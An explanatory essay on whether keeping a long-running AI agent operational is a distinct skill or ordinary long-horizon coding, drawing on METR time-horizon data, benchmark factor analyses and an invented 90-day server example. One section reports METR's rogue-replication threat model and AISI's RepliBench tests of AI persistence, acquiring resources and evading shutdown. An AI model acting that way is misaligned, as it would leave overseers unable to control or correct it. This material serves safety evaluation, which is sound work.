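# Whether AI self-maintenance is a distinct skill or ordinary long-horizon coding

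## What keeping an AI agent running involves

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. Most agents do a single job and then stop, but others run for weeks or months, watching a data feed or answering questions as they arrive. These long-running agents need upkeep, which is all the work that keeps them running acceptably after setup. In AI self-maintenance, the agent does this work instead of a human administrator.

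There are two views of what keeping an AI agent running demands. On the coding view, upkeep is ordinary software engineering over a long period, and agents will master it as they complete longer coding tasks. On the separate-skill view, upkeep requires constant monitoring, diagnosis of unforeseen failures and judgment as conditions change, and agents may not gain these abilities by improving at bounded coding tasks. Few authors argue for either view under these names, but much recent evidence bears on both.

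### The parts of a long-running agent

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of the field, treats an agent as a configured system with four elements: the model, the harness around it, the environment the agent acts on, and the person or institution that gives it authority to act. The harness, also called the scaffold, is the ordinary software that supplies the model's tools, memory, schedule and restarts. A finer division helps with upkeep because the parts fail in different ways.

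The model is a large file of numbers, usually stored on a vendor's machines, and the agent reaches it over the internet. The numbers do not wear out, but the vendor can retire that version of the model or change the terms of access.

The scaffold is code, and it depends on other code that developers keep revising. Zhu and Cai note that in a working deployment the scaffold also contains the credential handling, cost limits, monitoring, retries, checkpoints and recovery procedures. Much of an agent's apparent resilience therefore comes from ordinary software that someone wrote in advance.

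Memory files exist because the model keeps nothing between calls except what the scaffold feeds back to it. The files have to stay readable and accurate, and the relevant part has to fit into the amount of text the model can take in at once.

The host machine needs disk space, a network connection and security patches. Accounts need someone's payment details, along with passwords, access keys and certificates, most of which expire. Outside services, such as search engines, databases and mail, change when their owners decide to change them.

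All of this costs money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the running cost over a given period as

C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry,

where the terms stand for model calls, external tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failures and repeated attempts. Their paper concerns agents that would pay these bills from their own earnings. An ordinary agent has a sponsor who pays, but the last term matters to the sponsor too, since an agent stuck in a failing loop goes on spending.

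An agent can get worse without any change to its model, because its performance also depends on the rest of the system. Zhu and Cai point out that changing the commands available to a model, or the form of the feedback it receives, can alter results.

### Ninety days on a rented server

Suppose a university group rents a small server and installs an AI agent on it as a research assistant. The agent searches a literature database for new papers each night, writes notes into its memory files, and answers the group's questions through a web page during the day. A short restart script on the same server checks every minute whether the agent's process is running and starts it again if it isn't. The mishaps in this invented case are common in server work.

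On day 4 the hosting company reboots the machine. The script starts the agent again, and nobody learns that anything happened.

On day 19, logs and downloaded papers fill the disk. The process keeps running and answering questions, but it can no longer save notes, and one memory file is left half-written. The next morning, a student sees an error message and deletes the old logs.

On day 37, the certificate that proves the server's identity to web browsers expires because nobody set up automatic renewal. Browsers warn visitors away, but on the server everything looks normal except that no questions arrive.

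On day 52, the literature database shuts down the interface the agent used to search it. Every query returns an error until someone reads the new documentation and rewrites the code.

On day 66, the scaffold gets a question about the first weeks of the project and opens the file that was cut off on day 19. It cannot parse the file and crashes. The restart script starts it again, and it returns to the unfinished question, opens the same file and crashes. This repeats every minute until somebody intervenes. The server keeps backups of the last 30 nights, but they all contain the damaged file.

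Meanwhile, the answers have been getting worse since around day 60. The agent has several hundred notes, many of them out of date, and the scaffold picks the ones that share the most words with the question, so old conclusions displace newer ones. No error message appears. Members of the group ask fewer questions and don't think much about why.

Software engineers conventionally sort maintenance into four classes. Corrective maintenance repairs a fault that has already appeared. Adaptive maintenance keeps software usable when its environment changes. Perfective maintenance improves software that still works, and preventive maintenance removes a weakness before it causes a failure. The six events fall into these classes as follows.

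| Event | Class | Effect of the restart script | What a repair takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot, day 4 | None needed | Complete cure | Nothing more |
| Full disk, day 19 | Corrective; preventive if someone caps the logs | None, since the process is alive | Free some space, then check what failed to save |
| Expired certificate, day 37 | Corrective; preventive if renewed in time | None | Renew it and automate the next renewal |
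| Changed interface, day 52 | Adaptive | None | Read the documentation, rewrite the query code, test it |
| Damaged memory file, day 66 | Corrective | Endless crashes | Trace the damage, then rebuild the notes or do without them |
| Declining answers, from about day 60 | Probably perfective | None | Establish that there is a decline, find the cause, reorganise the notes |

So the script fixes one event in six and makes another worse. Two routine pieces of configuration, a size limit on the logs and a renewal job, would have done more by preventing two of the failures. That supports the view that self-maintenance is ordinary long-horizon coding, and so does the small size of the repairs. A competent administrator who already knew what was wrong could probably finish most of them within an hour or two.

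The phrase "who already knew what was wrong" matters, however, because the four classes sort changes by their purpose and leave out how anyone finds out that a change is needed. On day 52 the database returned an explicit error, but on day 37 the only symptom on the server was an absence of visitors, which a holiday could also have caused. With the declining answers, one cannot even choose the class before diagnosing the problem, because the same symptom would have called for adaptive work if the vendor had altered the model.

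Repairs can also do damage. Qu and colleagues call it an open problem to update an agent's memory, prompts or strategies without introducing regressions, meaning new faults in things that used to work. They add that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small early error can spread through later steps. For example, an agent that tidied its notes around day 70 might delete ones it still needed.

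### The task horizon

The coding view rests on a trend in the task horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the task horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

To obtain it, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks in its collection, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the result. An agent then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs that reached a passing score by cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve that relates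 the chance of success to task length. One can write such a curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at around 30 minutes. Those values imply a β of roughly 0.8, and the curve then gives about a 91% chance of success on a ten-minute task and about 29% on an eight-hour one. Success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR found that the earlier GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

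METR (2026) describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, and a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for two hours. The restart script in the example ran for 90 days but could not have solved a one-minute problem it had no instructions for. Zhu and Cai similarly point out that human completion time is a proxy for a task's complexity, not a measure of how long an agent can safely go without supervision.

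METR also has a rule about what counts as one task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. In a long task, the parts depend on each other. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This rule determines whether 90 days of upkeep is one long task or many short ones. The certificate and the changed interface look like separate short jobs. The damaged file does not, because nobody could explain the crash on day 66 without knowing about the full disk on day 19.

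Measured horizons have risen quickly, with wide margins of error. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

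Models then began to exceed the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably. Since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, its chart has carried a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Earlier work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already suggested a ceiling. METR had scored a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task, and it reached only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed tasks that looked faulty.

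In November 2026, METR replaced the chart with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one human working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal takes the working-week figure from the news site The Information, so it deserves less confidence than METR's own numbers, though it is a plausible order of magnitude given the earlier trend.

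The models did poorly on the update's tests of judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that a model can succeed at checkable tasks and still do poorly at tasks that require judgment, though neither test resembles looking after a server.

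OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the company's agents went from succeeding at 23% of research tasks of two to four hours to succeeding at 46%. By kind of work, agents succeeded at 79% of the monitoring of training runs (the long computations that produce a model), but only 25% of writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These figures count against a crude version of the separate-skill view, in which monitoring is hard and coding is easy. They don't count against the rest of that view, because a person who assigns an agent to a training run has already decided that the run needs watching, and the two kinds of work may differ in length and difficulty.

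### Where the question arose

Interest in whether agents can keep themselves running began with a worry about safety. In 2023 METR started testing whether language models could gain resources, copy themselves and cope with new problems, which it called autonomous replication and adaptation. In November 2024 it set out a threat model named rogue replication, which it defines as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently from humans, and to evade shutdown. It judges how near the danger is partly by extrapolating task horizons. The university group's assistant doesn't need to acquire resources or evade shutdown, but somebody or something still has to maintain the resources it uses.

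*RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides autonomous replication into four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence, which means keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods. It tests these capabilities separately, using 20 families of tests. In 15 of the families, the best of the seven models in the original study had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models did well where an interface was clearly defined, as on the websites of computing providers, but struggled to set up robust, persistent deployments from scratch. Newer models have long since replaced the ones AISI tested, so these scores are out of date.

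The design of the persistence tests is less outdated. AISI's published example asks an agent to build a control system for a network of machines to a fixed specification, which is a construction task with a clear end. An agent could pass without having to keep the finished system running through a full disk or an expired certificate. AISI adds that success on every component would not guarantee success at the whole.

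## What would make upkeep a separate skill

A construction task like AISI's is a reasonable test of upkeep only if building a system and keeping it running require the same ability. But "the same ability" can mean several things, so people who disagree about upkeep may just be using the phrase differently.

Upkeep could be a separate skill from coding in any of five ways, and one could be true without the others. The work itself could differ, or the models that do it well could be different from those that code well. Training on code might not improve it. Agents might master it later than expected from their task horizons. It might also require a component outside the model, such as a scheduler.

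### Five ways for a skill to be separate

The easiest difference to show would be one of content, where success at upkeep depends on work that coding tasks seldom include. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) claims something similar about incident triage, the initial assessment of a failure in a live service. It reports that when tracing a failure leads from one service to another, agents usually fail because they don't find the relevant code, and editing the code is the lesser problem. The evidence is thin, since by its own account the work relies here on one benchmark written by practitioners and one anecdote.

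Even where upkeep and ordinary coding differ in content, the same models may do well at both. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, sorts benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and compares how they rank models. The median rank correlation is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, so a model that ranks high on a maths contest also tends to rank high on a programming exercise.

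For upkeep scores to vary independently, a model's coding results would have to predict its upkeep results less well than one coding test predicts another. Coding results are themselves uneven. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is a benchmark of about 100 engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases. The task scores of its two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlate at only 0.42. The two differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. Because coding tasks already produce such differences, one leading coding model beating another on a few upkeep problems would not by itself show that upkeep is a separate skill.

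By the transfer criterion, upkeep is a separate skill if training a model only on coding tasks makes it better at coding but no better at upkeep. This is the sense of "separate" that matters most to someone deciding what to train on. The criterion is strict, as Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) show in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They tested seven published models that other groups had trained further on records of agents resolving bug reports, in the style of the benchmark SWE-bench. The tests included three other tasks from Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified: writing a missing method, finishing a half-written one, and repairing a corrupted one. They also included self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

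The seven models did worse than the models they started from in 18 of 28 comparisons, and better in ten. Six of the seven scored lower on repairing code, even though that seems closest to fixing bug reports. These were small open models with one attempt per problem, and a couple of them sometimes ignored the required output format, so the smaller declines may be noise. Still, if failed transfer proved that two skills were separate, repairing a Django method and resolving a Django bug report would have to count as separate skills.

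Training can also carry over between kinds of work that look unrelated. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier result from the same group, which trained a model on long office tasks that included no software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of coding problems, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. On this evidence, office work and coding aren't separate in training, even though they differ in content.

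Timing is relevant when upkeep lags behind coding, so that an agent fails upkeep problems short enough for its task horizon. A delay by itself may only mean that upkeep is hard. On the hardest task in ExpertCrowd-SWE, which involves adding an export format to a compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. Agents will probably master that task later than most others, but it is still coding. A delay that grows as coding horizons lengthen would be better evidence of a separate skill, because agents' progress at coding would not be producing similar progress at upkeep.

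Lastly, upkeep might need something outside the model. A model produces output only when the scaffold calls it, so it cannot start a disk check by itself. Zhu and Cai distinguish three improvements that people tend to lump together as greater autonomy: the model may choose better actions through the same interface; the harness may offer it more tools; or authorisation, checking and recovery may become more reliable. A better model directly supplies only the first.

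However, the missing component can be very simple, like the renewal job that the university group's server lacked. Upkeep can therefore depend on a component outside the model that is still ordinary code a coding agent could write.

### What each view predicts

Hardly anyone has published predictions in this form, so the last two columns of the table are reconstructions from what each view assumes.

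| Separate in | Would confirm it | Would refute it | The coding view predicts | The separate-skill view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Failed upkeep runs mostly go wrong before any repair begins | They mostly go wrong during the repair | Finding faults is debugging, which coding tasks already exercise | Noticing and judging decide the outcome, and coding tasks seldom exercise them |
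| Scores | Among models of similar age, upkeep tracks coding less closely than one coding test tracks another | Upkeep tracks coding just as closely | Just as closely | Less closely |
| Training | Training on code improves other coding tasks but not upkeep | Upkeep improves about as much as other coding tasks do | Upkeep improves too | Upkeep improves little, or only in the repair stage |
| Timing | Agents do worse at upkeep than at coding problems that take people equally long, and the gap grows | Success rates match, or the gap closes | No gap, or a short and steady delay | A gap that widens as coding horizons lengthen |
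| Components | A model fails without a scheduler or durable memory, succeeds with them, and doesn't build them itself | The additions change nothing, or the agent builds them when it needs them | Agents write the missing pieces | Someone else has to supply them, and they may not be enough |

Some rows matter more to the dispute than others. A difference in content is compatible with the coding view, because databases and video games also differ in content and both are software. The coding view would be hard to defend if scores, training and timing all went against it. The separate-skill view could still be right even if the two sets of scores were highly correlated, provided developers had been training for upkeep all along.

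### A test with matched working times

The cleanest experiment would give the same models two sets of problems, one of coding and one of upkeep, matched for how long they take a skilled person. Professionals would attempt both sets first, to supply the times. The experimenter would then fit METR's curve to each set separately, so that every model had a coding horizon h_code and an upkeep horizon h_upkeep. The quantity of interest is their ratio,

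R = h_code / h_upkeep,

which converts into a delay. If coding horizons double every D days and upkeep follows the same path later, upkeep lags by

L = D × log₂ R.

For example, a model with a coding horizon of eight hours and an upkeep horizon of two hours has an R of 4, or two doublings. At METR's estimate of 89 days per doubling, its upkeep is about six months behind its coding. With a β of 0.8, as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model would succeed at about 75% of two-hour coding problems and 50% of two-hour upkeep problems.

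The way R varies then distinguishes most of the meanings in the table:

- If R is close to 1 for every model, upkeep isn't late.
- If R is about 4 for every model, upkeep is late, but coding scores still predict upkeep scores.
- If R is 1.5 for one model and 10 for another released in the same month, the scores vary independently.
- If R keeps rising from one generation of models to the next, upkeep is improving more slowly than coding.
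- If further training on code alone lengthens h_code and leaves h_upkeep where it was, the training doesn't transfer.
- If R drops when the experimenter adds a scheduler or durable memory, a component was missing.

Differences in content don't show up in R. To find them, somebody has to read the records of failed runs and note where each one went wrong.

The hard part is deciding what counts as working time. In the university group's case, renewing the certificate takes minutes, but a person might have to look after the server for weeks before it needs renewing. If the professional's clock starts when someone reports the fault, the test leaves out the watching, which is much of what the separate-skill view is about. One remedy is to run each upkeep problem in three versions. In the first, the agent learns the cause of the fault at the start. In the second, it learns only that something is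 wrong. In the third, it gets a working service to look after, and a fault may or may not occur. The drop in success from the first version to the second measures the difficulty of diagnosis, and the further drop in the third measures the difficulty of noticing a fault. Time spent watching would have to be recorded separately, because adding it to the repair time would make a five-minute job look like a month-long one.

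Sampling error is another problem. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was about eleven times the bottom, so a ratio of 4 in a single model could easily be due to chance. The experiment would need many problems and many models, all released around the same time. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which inflates correlations.

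Both sets should run through the same scaffold, which is difficult with existing benchmarks. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair broken production systems, points out that three earlier benchmarks in this area each use their own custom integrations, which makes results hard to compare. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) offers a partial solution. It uses results from several agentic coding benchmarks to estimate separate ability scores for each model and each scaffold, then uses those scores to predict how well an untested combination of the two will do. The same method could show whether a model's poor upkeep score is due to its scaffold.

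### Programmers, debuggers and administrators

People have asked a similar question about each other for decades, and the best-known version is whether good programmers are good debuggers. Ahmadzadeh, Elliman and Higgins (2005) studied this in beginners in *An analysis of patterns of debugging among novice computer science students*. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students’ Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025) summarises their work and a later study as finding that good debuggers are usually good programmers, but not always the other way around.

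That asymmetry can arise simply because fewer students count as good debuggers than as good programmers, so it doesn't show that debugging takes programming ability plus something else. Suppose that out of 100 students, 50 are good programmers, 30 are good debuggers, and 20 are both. Then 67% of the good debuggers are good programmers, but only 40% of the good programmers are good debuggers. The size of the overlap is more informative. If the skills were unrelated, about 15 students would be good at both, and if every good debugger were a good programmer, 30 would be. An overlap of 20 would mean that the skills are related but far from identical.

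The later study, Fitzgerald and colleagues' *Debugging* (2008), gives more direct evidence about where the difficulty lies. Students found 70% of all the bugs and fixed 97% of those, or about 68% overall, so nearly all of their failures were failures to find the bug. Zander, Simon and colleagues had 21 students from seven universities in the United States and Britain write a solution to a typical introductory problem, then debug a version that ran but contained logical errors. Each student did both kinds of work, as each model would in the matched test. But the programs were short, and the students knew they were looking for bugs. An administrator often doesn't know there is a bug to find, so the results are some evidence about diagnosis but little about vigilance.

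Psychologists have studied something closer to upkeep, called complex problem solving, in which a person has to control an unfamiliar system that changes as they work on it. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of how this ability relates to intelligence. Earlier researchers had proposed everything from the two being completely separate to their being the same thing, and almost four decades of studies had produced contradictory results. A few upkeep benchmarks probably won't settle the equivalent question about models quickly.

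The strongest human precedent for the coding view is site reliability engineering (SRE), the branch of software engineering that keeps live services working. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on SRE, defines it as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team." Google hired 50–60% of these engineers through its normal process for software engineers. The rest had 85–99% of the skills that process requires, plus rarer knowledge, mostly of networks and the internals of the Unix operating system. Google found no practical difference in performance between the two groups.

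This is good evidence that strong software engineers can learn to run services, but weaker evidence that coding ability is all they need. Everyone in the comparison had met or nearly met Google's coding standard and had gone into operations work, so it may leave out people who code well but run services badly. The same chapter also describes the traditional system administrator's job as needing markedly different skills from a product developer's.

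Google's engineers also do little monitoring themselves, because software interprets the signals and calls them only when someone has to act. Engineers with a written playbook then restore service about three times as fast as those who improvise. An agent without monitoring software or a playbook would lack the support that Google's engineers have when they succeed at operations.

### Why models may divide differently

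Skills that usually occur together in people may not occur together in models, because models acquire them differently. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that most people score almost perfectly on simple visual and abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. On the hardest part of GPQA, highly skilled people from outside the question's field get 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model gets 95%.

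The *ADELE technical blog* adds that mapping human abilities took psychologists decades, and that models may need a different range of tests, just as children and adults do. Upkeep is plausibly one area where the tests should differ. People who look after servers have usually spent years living with the consequences of their own changes, while a model may have read thousands of incident reports without ever having to keep a system running the following week.

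So the better evidence is in the scores of models themselves. The usual tool is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why many test scores rise and fall together. It treats a model's score on benchmark j as

z_j = λ_j1 f_1 + λ_j2 f_2 + … + ε_j,

where each f is a hidden ability, each λ (a loading) states how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and ε_j is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark. If upkeep were a separate skill in the sense of independent scores, several upkeep benchmarks would load on a factor that coding benchmarks mostly did not share.

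The four-axis index, published in September 2026, is the newest of these analyses. It fits four abilities and predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a single index does. One axis covers agentic work, and the benchmarks that define it include SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance jobs. Models that do well on long coding tasks therefore seem to do well on other long tasks too, which is consistent with the view that upkeep is ordinary long-horizon coding. But only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and repeated runs produced consistent axes only after extra assumptions were added.

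Louis Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) has more complete data. It covers 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, and its main tests use the 96 configurations with a score on every benchmark. A single component accounts for 79.4% of the total variation in scores. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share.

Some of this reflects age, since newer models tend to be better at everything. After Louis Zhu removed each benchmark's linear trend with release date, the largest factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for that fall includes zero, so its size is uncertain. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work did not form their own factor under the rule he had fixed in advance. The looser three-factor solution did group them, but it also split coding. Terminal-Bench, in which agents complete set tasks at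 a command line, was grouped with office work, while the scientific coding benchmark SciCode was grouped mainly with academic knowledge. If that pattern holds up, "coding" is too broad a category to compare upkeep with.

He also predicted each work benchmark from the other eleven. A plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement is small and disappears with a different family of statistical methods, but it suggests that benchmarks can contain some extra information without measuring a separate ability.

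Earlier analyses all find one dominant factor but differ on how much of the variance it explains. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70%, with up to three components larger than chance would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75%, from 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds 90%, but from only 19 models and five older benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of 0.04 between a test of writing short programs and a harder general knowledge test that was not among those five. The choice of benchmarks and models clearly affects the estimate.

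Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the main component explains only about half the variance in benchmark scores. A second component, of borderline significance, is high for models that do well at agentic tasks and relatively badly at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because most of the models that score highest on it are Anthropic's Claude models.

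Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, so raising it improves the model everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but upkeep would come along with coding in the deep world and only if someone trained for it in the contingent one. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding doesn't seem to have made its models exceptional at maths.

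Operations work is largely missing from this evidence. None of Louis Zhu's twelve benchmarks tests keeping a live service running, though Terminal-Bench comes closest. The five older benchmarks don't test it either, nor do the benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's two components. Because these tests leave out upkeep, a general factor drawn from them doesn't show that upkeep belongs to it.

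Researchers could fill this gap using a check that Louis Zhu proposes for any new benchmark. They would remove the effect of release date, test whether the benchmark separates from the general factor, and finally test whether several factors predict its scores better than a plain average does. The prediction step works only if the collection already includes related benchmarks. A lone upkeep benchmark could look like noise even if it measured something real, so researchers would need to add several or compare its scores with how well agents keep actual services running.

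## The argument that upkeep is ordinary long-horizon coding

Until someone collects those scores, the coding view depends on an argument. Nobody seems to have published the whole of it, but it needs four premises:

1. Upkeep breaks down into software tasks.
2. Each task has a length, measured in a skilled person's working time.
3. The growth in agents' task horizons extends to tasks of this kind.
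4. Ordinary software can supply everything else, by waking the agent, raising alarms and restarting it after a crash.

If all four premises are true, an agent will be able to keep itself running once its horizon is comfortably longer than the longest repair it needs. METR relied on something close to premises 2 and 3 when it judged whether OpenAI's models could operate independently. Premises 1 and 4 are reconstructions of what the coding view requires.

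### Breaking upkeep into tasks

In the university group's case, every repair consisted of commands and edits, such as deleting logs, renewing a certificate or rewriting a query. METR's test collection also contains small upkeep tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes questions that take a person less than a minute, including some about which team at a company should investigate an alert. In one nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.

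An agent can also do some of its upkeep in advance by building software. Among the tasks that would take an expert more than 20 hours, METR lists "Setting up LLM inference that is robust to hardware failures." Inference is the computation that produces a model's output, so an agent that ran its own model could use such a system to keep running after a disk or processor failed. A few days of coding would then replace many emergency repairs. This task illustrates the view that upkeep is ordinary long-horizon coding, though METR offered it only as an example of a long software task.

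The objection is that in all these examples, someone has already separated the job from its surroundings. Kwa and colleagues say their tasks usually need much less context than a task in the middle of a larger project, and the question about the alert provides the alert at the start. So the premise is easy to accept for repairs that someone has already described, but doubtful for working out what needs repair.

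### Measuring how long the work takes

Most of the repairs on the rented server were short, but a repair's length depends heavily on who does it, so they may be harder for current agents than their length suggests. Kwa and colleagues took five issues from one of METR's internal code repositories and compared how long the code's maintainers and outside contractors spent on them. In one issue, a typical piece of upkeep, a data-processing step had crashed because a file was missing. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes, and a contractor took 81. Across the issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

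An agent that has run a system for months should resemble the maintainer. But it knows the system's history only through its notes, so it may work more like a contractor who is new to the system every day. The difference between the maintainer's 5 minutes and the contractor's 81 is four doublings, or about a year of progress at METR's estimate of 89 days per doubling. The experiment was small and used models from 2024, so the exact ratio matters less than how large the ambiguity is.

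The premise is also useful only if human working time predicts how hard a task is for an agent, and plausible measures of length sometimes predict very little. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the length of a video had little effect on how well models answered questions about it. Even the length of the relevant footage made no clear difference when METR ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with the price of the job, although price should roughly reflect hours of work.

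Upkeep may not get much harder as the period gets longer. A server that runs quietly for 90 days doesn't require 30 times as many decisions as one that runs quietly for three, so a long period of operation isn't necessarily too hard for an agent. This helps the view that upkeep is ordinary coding answer the objection that 90 days of upkeep is a 90-day task. But it also means that a longer task horizon might not be strong evidence that an agent can handle upkeep.

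### Whether horizon growth extends to upkeep

METR's cross-domain study is the broadest test of whether time horizons grow on tasks other than METR's own. It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and a way to estimate how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed a value for the slope of the success curve, so the individual estimates are noisy.

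As of mid-2025, AI models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, competition maths and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling only about every 20 months.

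Computer use is an encouraging comparison for the coding view. If coding horizons were 50 times as long as upkeep horizons, upkeep would be 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling. METR found computer use to be behind by about the same amount. Such a delay can have a mundane cause. OSWorld, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

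Self-driving is a less encouraging comparison. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows twofold. The ratio between them therefore grows 16-fold, and the separate-skill view predicts this kind of widening gap. Driving also resembles upkeep in some ways, since it is continuous, the surroundings change, and a rare mistake can do serious harm. But Tesla's software is a specialised driving system, METR had to measure it with an entirely different method, and a single case is weak evidence of a pattern.

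Self-driving was the only domain in the study that METR measured outside a benchmark. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. It doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. The premise could still hold if the gap is a constant factor, but not if the growth rate is much lower on real work.

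Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks in METR's collection on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, a novel situation or a changing environment. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, and the researchers found no plateau that affected only the messier ones.

This is good but limited evidence for the premise, because even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. The researchers say that the environments typically change little unless the agent acts on them, very few tasks punish a single mistake, and few require careful use of a scarce resource. The rented server, by contrast, had a changing environment, a disk that filled up, and a half-written file that caused a crash 47 days later. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic calls many of METR's tasks "extremely unrealistic"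 and warns against reading too much even into the 80% horizons. Unrealistic tasks could still reveal the right growth rate, but only if performance on realistic tasks improves equally fast, which is disputed.

The records of failed runs show more directly what improved. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only two. The restart script also kept repeating an unsuccessful action on day 66, so progress on bounded tasks has already brought one ability that upkeep needs. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4, although its failures were on harder tasks. Agents also still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information.

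### Supplying the waking, alarms and restarts

A scheduler can wake an agent every hour, and a few lines of code can warn it that a disk is nearly full. Neither requires a better model. The software around the model also makes a large difference on METR's coding tasks. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its usual scaffold, and estimated that the horizon would be under an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. That difference is much larger than the 25-minute improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although the two sets of tasks were not identical and METR suspects that Codex suits a different kind of work.

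But somebody has to decide what the alarms should watch for. If a person decides, that person is doing part of the upkeep. If the agent decides, it has to foresee how its own system might fail, which is harder than writing the code. A capable agent could probably foresee a full disk or an expired certificate, since both are common. It would have more trouble foreseeing the decline in the university group's answers, because no standard measurement would have crossed a limit.

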